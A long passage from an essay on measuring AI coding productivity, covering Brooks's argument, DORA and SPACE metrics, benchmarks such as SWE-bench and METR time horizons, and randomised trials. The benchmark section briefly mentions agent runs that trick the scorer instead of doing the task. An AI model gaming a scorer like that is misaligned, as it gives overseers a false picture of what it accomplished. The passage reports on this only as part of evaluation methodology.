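The conclusion follows from the ceiling in the time-share formula, 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of effort that goes to accidental tasks. The ceiling reaches ten only when *p* is 0.9.

Brooks had no measurements for the fourth premise. He wrote that he believed conceptual work took most of the time. Jones's breakdown of software costs in 2012 gives some support, though it divides the work differently: 25% for coding, 30% for finding and fixing bugs, and the rest for documents, meetings and management. Eliminating the coding would raise productivity by a factor of 1.33, and eliminating the work on bugs as well would raise it by a factor of 2.2.

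Brooks expected a tenfold improvement from many innovations pursued together, so his claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He also thought companies could gain enormously by buying software instead of building it, since a program used by *n* customers multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*.

Tool vendors at the time were promising more. *Fourth-generation languages* generated a program from a developer's description of a report or screen. *CASE tools* (computer-aided software engineering) did something similar from design diagrams. Some users were enthusiastic too. In a report printed just before Albrecht's guideline, the University of Iowa Hospitals listed faster development first among the advantages of its application generator.

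Independent assessments were less favorable. Robert Glass, in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2002), put the gain from most new tools and techniques at between 5% and 35%, and remarked that somebody had at some point claimed a tenfold benefit for most of them. Prechelt's median of 14% falls in that range. Many buyers of CASE tools gained nothing because they stopped using them. In 1992 Kemerer cited an estimate that 70% of the tools were never used a year after their introduction. *An Empirical Test of Object-Based Output Measurement Metrics*, a working paper from New York University, argued that function points needed retesting as a measure of output where developers used CASE tools, and tried counting the objects that made up a program instead.

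### Whether coding agents break the premises

Brooks dismissed artificial intelligence because he thought it could bring only marginal gains. The hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it", and a tool that helped with expression would leave that part undone. He was just as doubtful about "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem. He cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued that in most cases people had to specify the method of solution, not the problem. There were exceptions, such as programs for sorting, but Brooks found it hard to imagine how the technique could spread to ordinary software.

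The practice of stating only the problem has spread to ordinary software. A customer-support manager can ask an agent for the invoice download and leave the method and the testing to the agent. Brooks listed design and testing among the essential tasks, so the third premise no longer holds as he stated it. Agents refute the argument that the nature of software puts these tasks beyond the reach of tools. They don't refute his forecast, which covered only the decade after 1986, long before agents arrived.

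Deciding what to build is harder to hand over to agents. Brooks called it the hardest single part of the work, because clients do not know what they want until they have tried some version of it. Agents also help here by making prototypes easier to build, and rapid prototyping was one of the remedies Brooks proposed. But someone still has to try the prototype and decide what the software should do.

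*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. Of those surveyed, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted from creating things towards checking them. Vella and Blincoe call the new work of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work". These are engineers' impressions from a time when agents were only beginning to spread, but they fit Brooks's picture, with less time spent on expression and more on specification and checking.

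Brooks's arithmetic still holds because it applies to any tool, but the share of the work it depends on has changed. For a ten-hour job to go ten times as fast, the developer must spend no more than an hour in total on deciding, directing and checking, including any supervision the agent requires. Brooks thought the nature of software ruled that out, but whether it is possible now depends on the job and has to be measured.

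### Delivery metrics and SPACE

During the 2010s many companies turned from the size of programs to the speed at which teams release changes. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google later acquired, popularised four measures:

- *deployment frequency*: how often a team releases to production;
- *lead time for changes*: how long a commit takes to reach production;
- *change failure rate*: the share of releases that cause a failure;
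- *time to restore service*: how long the team takes to recover from one.

The first two measure speed and the others stability, so a team that rushes out bad code improves the first pair and worsens the second. All four measure a team's delivery process, not whether customers wanted the change. They can also fail to reflect a gain from AI. Lead time starts at the commit, so if an agent cuts the time needed to write the invoice download from four hours to one, but review and release take as long as before, lead time stays the same.

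Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, and several colleagues published the SPACE framework in 2021. The name stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Counts of commits and pull requests belong under activity, while performance covers results, such as whether the software works and customers use it. SPACE recommends that a company choose measures from at least three of the five dimensions and include at least one that asks developers for their own view. This makes it harder to mistake activity for productivity, but SPACE has no formula for combining the measures into a single figure that an evaluator could call uplift.

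### Measuring individuals, and Goodhart's law

In August 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, which proposed adding its own measures to DORA and SPACE. One was an analysis of what each individual contributed to the team's work. Another was the share of time developers spent in the "inner loop" of writing, building and testing code, which McKinsey said top technology companies wanted to be as high as 70%. McKinsey described one company where the most talented developers were spending too much time on design sessions and coordination, so the company changed their roles to let them code.

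Kent Beck, who created the Extreme Programming development method, and Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for engineers, published a reply the same month. They divided software work into four stages. Planning and coding are *effort*, the finished feature is *output*, a change in what customers do is an *outcome*, and the resulting revenue is *impact*. In their view, McKinsey's additions measured almost entirely effort and output, the stages that are easiest to measure and manipulate. They wanted companies to hold teams accountable for outcomes and impact.

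The two sides disagree partly about which parts of software work create value. If Brooks is right that design is the hard part, a company that moves its best people from design sessions to coding has misread its own figures. McKinsey's supporters can answer that managers must decide on staff and tools every quarter, whereas revenue arrives late and depends on prices, salespeople and competitors. A six-week trial of an AI tool has the same difficulty, since it can detect a change in coding time much more easily than a change in revenue.

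Beck gave an example from his time at Facebook. The company surveyed developers about their work, and for a year or so the answers were useful. Then it condensed them into a score, the score ended up in performance reviews, and managers began bargaining with their staff for better marks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

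Pull requests show how the law applies to AI. Suppose a team merges 40 a month, each worth about the same amount of work, and its manager sets a target of 60. The developer who builds the invoice download can submit it as three pull requests, one for the database query, one for the spreadsheet file and one for the button. This triples her count, but customers get the same download. Before the target, the number of pull requests was a fair guide to the amount of work because nobody had a reason to split them.

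Splitting a change by hand takes some effort, which used to limit the inflation. An agent will split changes on request, and can add unneeded tests and comments. The count also rises without any cheating when an agent opens a separate pull request for every small repair. When the company compares these inflated figures with sound ones from before AI, the error always makes uplift look larger.

### 187 markers of productivity

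Research on AI assistants uses all these measures and has added more. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies and found 187 different markers of productivity or something related to it. The typical study used about five. Studies reported even the time a task takes in forms that cannot be converted into one another, including seconds, percentage changes, ratings on an agreement scale and remarks in interviews. Wittig and colleagues therefore did not calculate an average effect. For the 27 studies that set out to examine productivity, they recorded only whether each result was positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

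| Kind of evidence | Results | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' perceptions | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

The way researchers reported their results mattered even more. Of the results for which they only described a tendency, 81% were positive, compared with 54% of those they tested statistically.

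The two rows mostly cover different questions, and a small gain counts for as much as a large one, so the gap between 71% and 55% does not show how much developers overestimate their own productivity. Several results often come from the same study, so Wittig and colleagues treat their own significance tests as exploratory. Part of the gap may also come from the questionnaires, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean either that it made no difference or that it slowed her down. The objective measures are not a neutral standard either, since they include counts of commits and pull requests, which AI can inflate.

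Few of the studies report enough information to explain why their results differ. Only 15 of the 27 discussed any factors that might have influenced the effect they found, such as the developers' experience or the difficulty of the tasks. Together they named 44 factors, 21 of which appeared only in the trial by Becker and colleagues, one of the few studies in the review with a negative main finding.

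## What coding benchmarks measure

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It measures how many of the tasks an AI system can complete alone, whereas the studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed measured people working with AI. A benchmark needs no volunteers or control group, so a company can publish a score on the day it releases a model. Converting that score into uplift requires several assumptions, most of which make AI look more useful than it is.

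### SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. One version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues from 12 repositories. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how it works:

1. The agent receives an issue that a project resolved in the past and the repository as it stood before the fix.
2. It writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.
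3. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs hidden tests. Some of them failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest passed before and should still pass.
4. The issue counts as solved only if every test passes. The *pass rate* is the share of issues solved.

Suppose the invoice download had reached customers with the bug that crashes it for anyone with no invoices yet. The hidden tests would run the download with an empty list of invoices and also check that the rest of the billing program still worked.

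Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. According to OpenAI, one reason is that developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. If the project fixed the crash by producing an empty spreadsheet, an agent whose fix displays "no invoices yet" may fail the test even though the issue didn't specify which to do.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

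A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks happen to be. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a unit that people can picture, human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and an independent reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure:

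1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The suite it used in early 2026 had 228.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock, typically four attempts to a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's figure instead.
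3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

5. METR reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how steeply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For an imaginary agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

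| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take humans. METR says agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

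The human times are the weakest part of the calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

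But the same proportional increase in human time can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend have to assume the next tenfold increase will resemble the last.

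### Why the strongest models are hard to separate

When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026, it calculated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Even the larger suite had few tasks that the latest models could not do. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

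An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success curve falls to 50%, and its failures determine where that point is. If the agent solves nearly everything, its horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks. Cotra notes that these are the tasks for which METR most often had to guess how long a human would take. Two models of quite different ability can fail the same three tasks and get the same horizon.

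METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR responded by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Information reported the new values, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with sevenfold at the pace METR calculated in January.

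### From task length to speed-up

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. A more modest inference is that if an agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time, a developer can hand over such tasks and get half of them done without doing any work on them. By that reasoning, if a developer's 40-hour week consists of twenty two-hour tasks, the agent with the two-hour horizon completes ten and she does the other ten in 20 hours, which makes her twice as fast.

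Results from early 2025 cast doubt on this reasoning. The best models could then solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help, but the developers in Becker's trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

The inference assumes that tasks are already well specified. METR writes its task instructions to contain everything a stranger needs, but a developer has to write those instructions herself and then check the agent's work. If this takes her half an hour per task, she spends ten hours on it across 20 tasks, plus 20 hours doing the tasks the agent failed. Her week's work then takes 30 hours instead of 40, so she is 1.33 times as fast.

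The result also depends on how well the developer knows the code. The professionals who set METR's human times had never seen the code before, and METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Our developer knows her project, and if a newcomer would need eight hours for what takes her two, the agent's chance of success falls from 50% to 23%. It then completes about five of her twenty tasks. She spends 30 hours on the rest and ten on supervision, so she saves no time.

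The tasks in METR's suite also involve no other people, so an agent never has to ask a customer which invoices she wants, persuade a colleague to change a shared database or wait for a reviewer. METR gives this as one reason even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Automatic scoring also favours the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best when a program can check them. Epoch AI looked for faster progress across several measures and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to verify. METR's November tests included some of this harder-to-verify work. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which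 METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Passing tests and getting merged

Code can pass every test and still be unusable. METR first compared automatic scoring with human review by having its staff review one model's code on 18 tasks. The code did substantially worse under human review. The tasks were large, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average.

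In March, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better judges. Four active maintainers, who decide what enters a project's main code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and they did not know which patches were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as full marks, and a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

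Even on this lenient scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers helped the agents by ignoring missing tests, which they would normally have asked for. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was widening, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. One half is therefore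 a reasonable figure for the agents of 2025 but may be too pessimistic for those of late 2026.

Suppose the agent passes the tests on ten of the developer's twenty tasks, as in the first calculation, but she would merge only five of those ten. If she has to redo the other five from scratch, she spends 30 hours doing tasks herself and ten on supervision, and again gains nothing. If she can repair each of the five in an hour, the week's work takes 35 hours and she is 1.14 times as fast. If she also knows beforehand which ten tasks the agent can manage and delegates only those, she saves five hours of supervision and is again 1.33 times as fast. GPT-5's pattern of consistent successes and failures suggests that a developer could learn to predict, at least in part, which tasks the agent can manage.

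### Work that people delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents performed on its researchers' work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which are far shorter than a week's work. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

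Naam (2026) estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. He put the benchmark horizon of the best model available on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

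The larger ratio is doubtful. Naam converted the horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using ones METR had measured. If β is about 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about eight hours, and the ratio falls from 133 to 40. Impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses, could account for some of the remaining gap. If one in five of the tasks researchers hand over can't be done as described, no model will reach 80% success at any task length. Still, only a very large error would close a gap of this size.

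The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a public test that comes closer to paid work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, in many fields besides programming. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

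That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but uplift would have grown much less. If a freelancer's projects all took equally long and she could hand over the ones an agent does well, with no time spent on checking, she would work 1.03 times as fast as before when agents do 2.5% of projects well, and 1.7 times as fast when they do 41.3% well. The index may also miss much of the help agents give, because a project that needs ten more minutes from a professional counts as a failure.

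### How published scores mislead

SWE-bench's issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on both and can then pass by reproducing a memorized fix. Since 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, a score close to 100% would be a reason to suspect memorization. METR keeps many of its tasks private and tests openly available models only through providers that store no data.

Scores also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the loop, and on how much computing the agent may use. METR chooses a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, then checks that the agent had a large enough budget and looks for runs where it tricked the scorer instead of doing the task. A company that skips these steps, or does them only for its own model, can publish a comparison that mostly reflects the set-up. Anthropic's 41.3% was for Fable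 5.2 at high effort, a setting that a customer may not want to pay for on every task.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time. One attempt at each task gives a score of 50%. If the company makes six attempts at each task and counts it as solved when any of them succeeds, the same agent scores 66%. A developer would benefit from the extra attempts only if she could recognise a successful one.

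Companies can also choose which results to publish. If two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, each will come out ahead on some by luck, and each company can advertise the ones its model won. Independent evaluators also leave gaps, though for more innocent reasons. METR warns that its list of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point the list omitted Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

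### Reading scores as a ranking

Some benchmark errors make AI look worse than it is. Overly strict tests reject good code, and a single attempt without feedback is not how people use agents. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, so hard tasks look shorter than they are; when ErnestScribbler allowed for the failures, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An agent can also be useful without finishing a task, for instance by finding the line that causes a crash. These errors make converting benchmark scores into uplift more uncertain, and accounting for them does not make the conversion possible. Even a 47% correction is small compared with the gaps between benchmarks and delegated work.

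Benchmarks are more dependable for ranking models. In METR's study with maintainers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet both on the tests and in the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. Small differences in score are less informative. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A company choosing between two models with similar scores would learn more by having its own developers review a few dozen patches from each.

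## What randomised trials found

Randomised trials measure people working with and without AI, so their results don't need to be converted into an estimate of how much AI helps, as benchmark scores do. The results still depend on who took part, what they worked on and what the researchers counted. The best-known trials also tested tools that are now well over a year old.

### One task for everyone

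Peng and colleagues used the simplest design, in which everyone does the same task. They advertised on Upwork, a freelancing site, for people to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read a request for a web page and produce the correct reply, without handling any network traffic. One group watched a one-minute video about Copilot and then used it. The other worked without it but could search the web. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

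Only 35 of the 45 people with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it finished, and the 56% time saving compares only those who finished. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, both average times are too low, probably more so in the group without Copilot, which lost more people, so the true saving could be larger. The choice of task is a bigger problem. As Becker and colleagues point out, most software work is nothing like it, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

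Google's researchers adapted the same task to make it more like their engineers' work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports the trial, in which 96 engineers received ten files of unfamiliar C++ code in the summer of 2024. To add a service that logged messages, they had to search Google's code, edit several files and get the tests to pass. Half of them used three of the company's AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and turned written instructions into code.

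The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the 114 minutes averaged by those without it. The better-known figure of 21% is adjusted for seniority, daily hours of coding and experience with AI. Its confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it is not statistically significant, although the unadjusted difference is.

In the Copilot trial, less experienced freelancers seemed to gain more, while in the Google trial, senior engineers seemed to gain more than junior ones, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

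### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments on 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot. Two of the paper's six researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft and Accenture randomly selected which developers could use Copilot for several months. The electronics manufacturer gave everyone access within weeks, in random order.

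Trials in normal jobs produce noisy data. Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks. Only 8.5% of those offered Copilot had signed up two weeks after the invitation. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. By then the developers without access were asking for it, and Microsoft ended the experiment in May.

Some developers who are offered a tool never use it, which dilutes its measured effect. To correct for this, economists divide the difference in output between developers who were offered the tool and those who weren't by the difference in the share who use it. Suppose developers who were offered Copilot complete 6% more pull requests, and their rate of use is 30 percentage points higher. The effect on a user is then 6/0.3, or 20%. The method is called instrumental variables, and it assumes that the offer changes output only by getting people to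 use the tool.

| Company | Change in pull requests among users | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. Accenture started another experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The incomplete data suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including these data lowers the overall gain to 21%.

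A company that pays for all its developers to have access to Copilot should expect average output to rise by less than 26%, because 30% to 40% of the developers in the trials never tried it. If 65% of a company's developers use it and their output rises by 26%, the average gain across all its developers is 17%.

Random assignment also can't correct for a tool that changes what a pull request contains. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Becker and colleagues object that developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces. In another sign of changed habits, Copilot users at Accenture compiled their code 92% more often, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether it worked.

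Researchers can also use these experiments to test methods that don't rely on randomisation. When Cui and colleagues ignored the random assignment and used difference-in-differences, the method that Chen and Stratton applied to 718 firms, they estimated an overall gain of 6% instead of 26%. At Accenture the error seems to have gone the other way, with an estimate of 53% instead of 18%. The randomised estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain much of these differences, but the results give no reason to assume that the simpler method always errs in the same direction.

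### METR's trial with 16 maintainers

Becker and colleagues wanted to test AI on real tasks, with an outcome that developers couldn't inflate by writing more code or splitting it up. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the projects had over 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

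Before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on a task, developers forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. They split any task that would take more than two hours, and they recorded their screens as they worked. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They then reported how much time they had spent on the task before review and how much after it.

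The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the coin flips had happened to assign AI to slightly harder tasks. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F*

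where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *AI* is 1 if she could use it and 0 if not. For two tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without. It came to 1.19, which is the 19% slowdown, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The forecasts can serve this purpose even though developers were wrong about whether AI would save them time. They only need to distinguish long tasks from short ones, and their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. Developers also made them before the coin flip, so the result couldn't influence the forecasts.

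### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found some support for five: that developers were too optimistic about AI and so overused it, that they knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, that the AI was unreliable, and that it lacked knowledge nobody had written down. They found evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence on the other nine.

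Unreliable output wasted time even when developers rejected it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before he deleted everything and wrote the code himself. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time.

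The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experts. One said an agent had no chance of doing better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. Another explained that some odd-looking lines had to stay because old data depended on them, information the model didn't have. Developers described AI more favourably on unfamiliar work. One was using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, for the first time. He thought the job would have taken him three hours longer without AI.

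These explanations are much less certain than the slowdown. The study had only 246 tasks, so dividing them into groups leaves few in each, and examining 20 factors is likely to turn up some patterns by chance. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

### Objections to the result

The most common objection is that 16 developers are too few. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so differences between fast and slow developers mostly cancel out, and the result stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for who did each task. This is good evidence that AI slowed down these 16 people but much weaker evidence about others, because the interval treats every task as a separate observation, so it does not reflect how much the result might change with another 16 developers. Becker and colleagues say their result does not show that AI slows down most developers.

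Critics also blame inexperience for the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. This may mean Cursor takes a long time to master, but one developer is weak evidence.

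Waiting for the AI explains only part of the slowdown. It took about 4% of developers' time, so if a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, removing the waiting still leaves 114. Developers were idle for somewhat more of their time when they could use AI, and one said he went on Twitter while he waited for it. Developers who stay distracted after the AI has finished lose more time, some of which they could recover by working on something else. For an employer, though, this lost time is still a real effect of the tool.

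The researchers relied on developers' own records of their hours, which the screen recordings support. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports. Twenty-seven tasks had not been through review when the study ended, so the researchers estimated how long revisions would take. Even when they assumed an hour of revisions for one condition and none for the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

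Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, although this difference could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, the trial underestimated how much they achieved with AI. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown.

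Little in these replies applies to today's agents, because the developers did most of the work in February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues thought more reliable AI might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### How a gain of 56%, a gain of 26% and a loss of 19% can all be right

The 56% and the 19% are changes in time, while the 26% is a change in output. Expressed as speeds, with 1 meaning no effect, the results are:

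| Trial | People and work | Speed with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers writing one small program | 2.3 | 1.3 to 9.1 |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | Google engineers on one task in unfamiliar code | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Cui and colleagues | Employees who used Copilot in their normal jobs | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Becker and colleagues | Maintainers on their own projects | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |

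Chance is unlikely to explain all of the differences, since the last interval does not overlap those of the two Copilot studies. Progress in AI can't explain them either, because the slowdown occurred with the newest tools.

The time-share formula can reconcile the two Copilot results. Suppose employees spend 37% of their week on coding that Copilot speeds up as much as it did for the freelancers, and it doesn't speed up the other 63%. The week's work then takes 0.63 + 0.37/2.26 = 0.79 times as long, so they get 26% more done. If the share is only 25%, as in Jones's breakdown of software costs, the gain is 16%, which is also within the interval that Cui and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that the freelancers' result applies to employees.

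Familiarity with the code can account for much of the gap between the freelancers and the maintainers. Suppose fixing a bug with AI takes both a maintainer and a newcomer 24 minutes, including writing the prompt, waiting, reading the result and correcting it. The maintainer already knows which lines to change and could fix the bug by hand in 20 minutes, so AI makes the job 20% longer. The newcomer would need an hour by hand, most of it spent reading the code, so AI cuts the time by 60%. In practice the newcomer may also miss mistakes in the AI's code that the maintainer would catch.

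A company should therefore look for the trial whose work most resembles its own instead of averaging all four. A team starting a small project in an unfamiliar language is more like the freelancers, while one maintaining an old system it knows well is more like METR's developers. Both teams should also allow for their AI tools being newer than those in the trials.

### Later maintenance and learning

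Code that saves one developer time now may take another developer longer to change later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested experimentally whether earlier use of AI makes code easier or harder to change later by hand. It found no clear effect, and at most a small improvement in code quality for one subgroup. This is reassuring about individual files, but the researchers still worried that developers who rely too much on AI might stop understanding their systems. They also noted that assistants had become much more capable in the half-year since the experiment.

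Anthropic published a trial in January 2026 that directly tested how using AI affects developers' understanding of their work. According to clawdbytes (2026), a software news site, 52 mostly junior engineers wrote code with a library that was new to them. Those who used an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a test of their understanding than those who used only web searches and documentation. Anthropic sells a coding tool, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

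The engineers with AI were not significantly faster either, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain. With 26 people in each group and as much variation as Prechelt found among programmers, it could reliably detect only time differences of about 39% or more.

Loss of skill would also complicate later measurements of uplift. Becker and colleagues note that if people who rely on AI become slower without it, the gap between working with and without AI grows even though they are no faster with AI than before. The developers in METR's trial were hard to speed up because they knew their code so well. Developers whose agents write most of their code may never know it that well, so a future trial could find a large uplift partly because work without AI has become slower.

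### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR again randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
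|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

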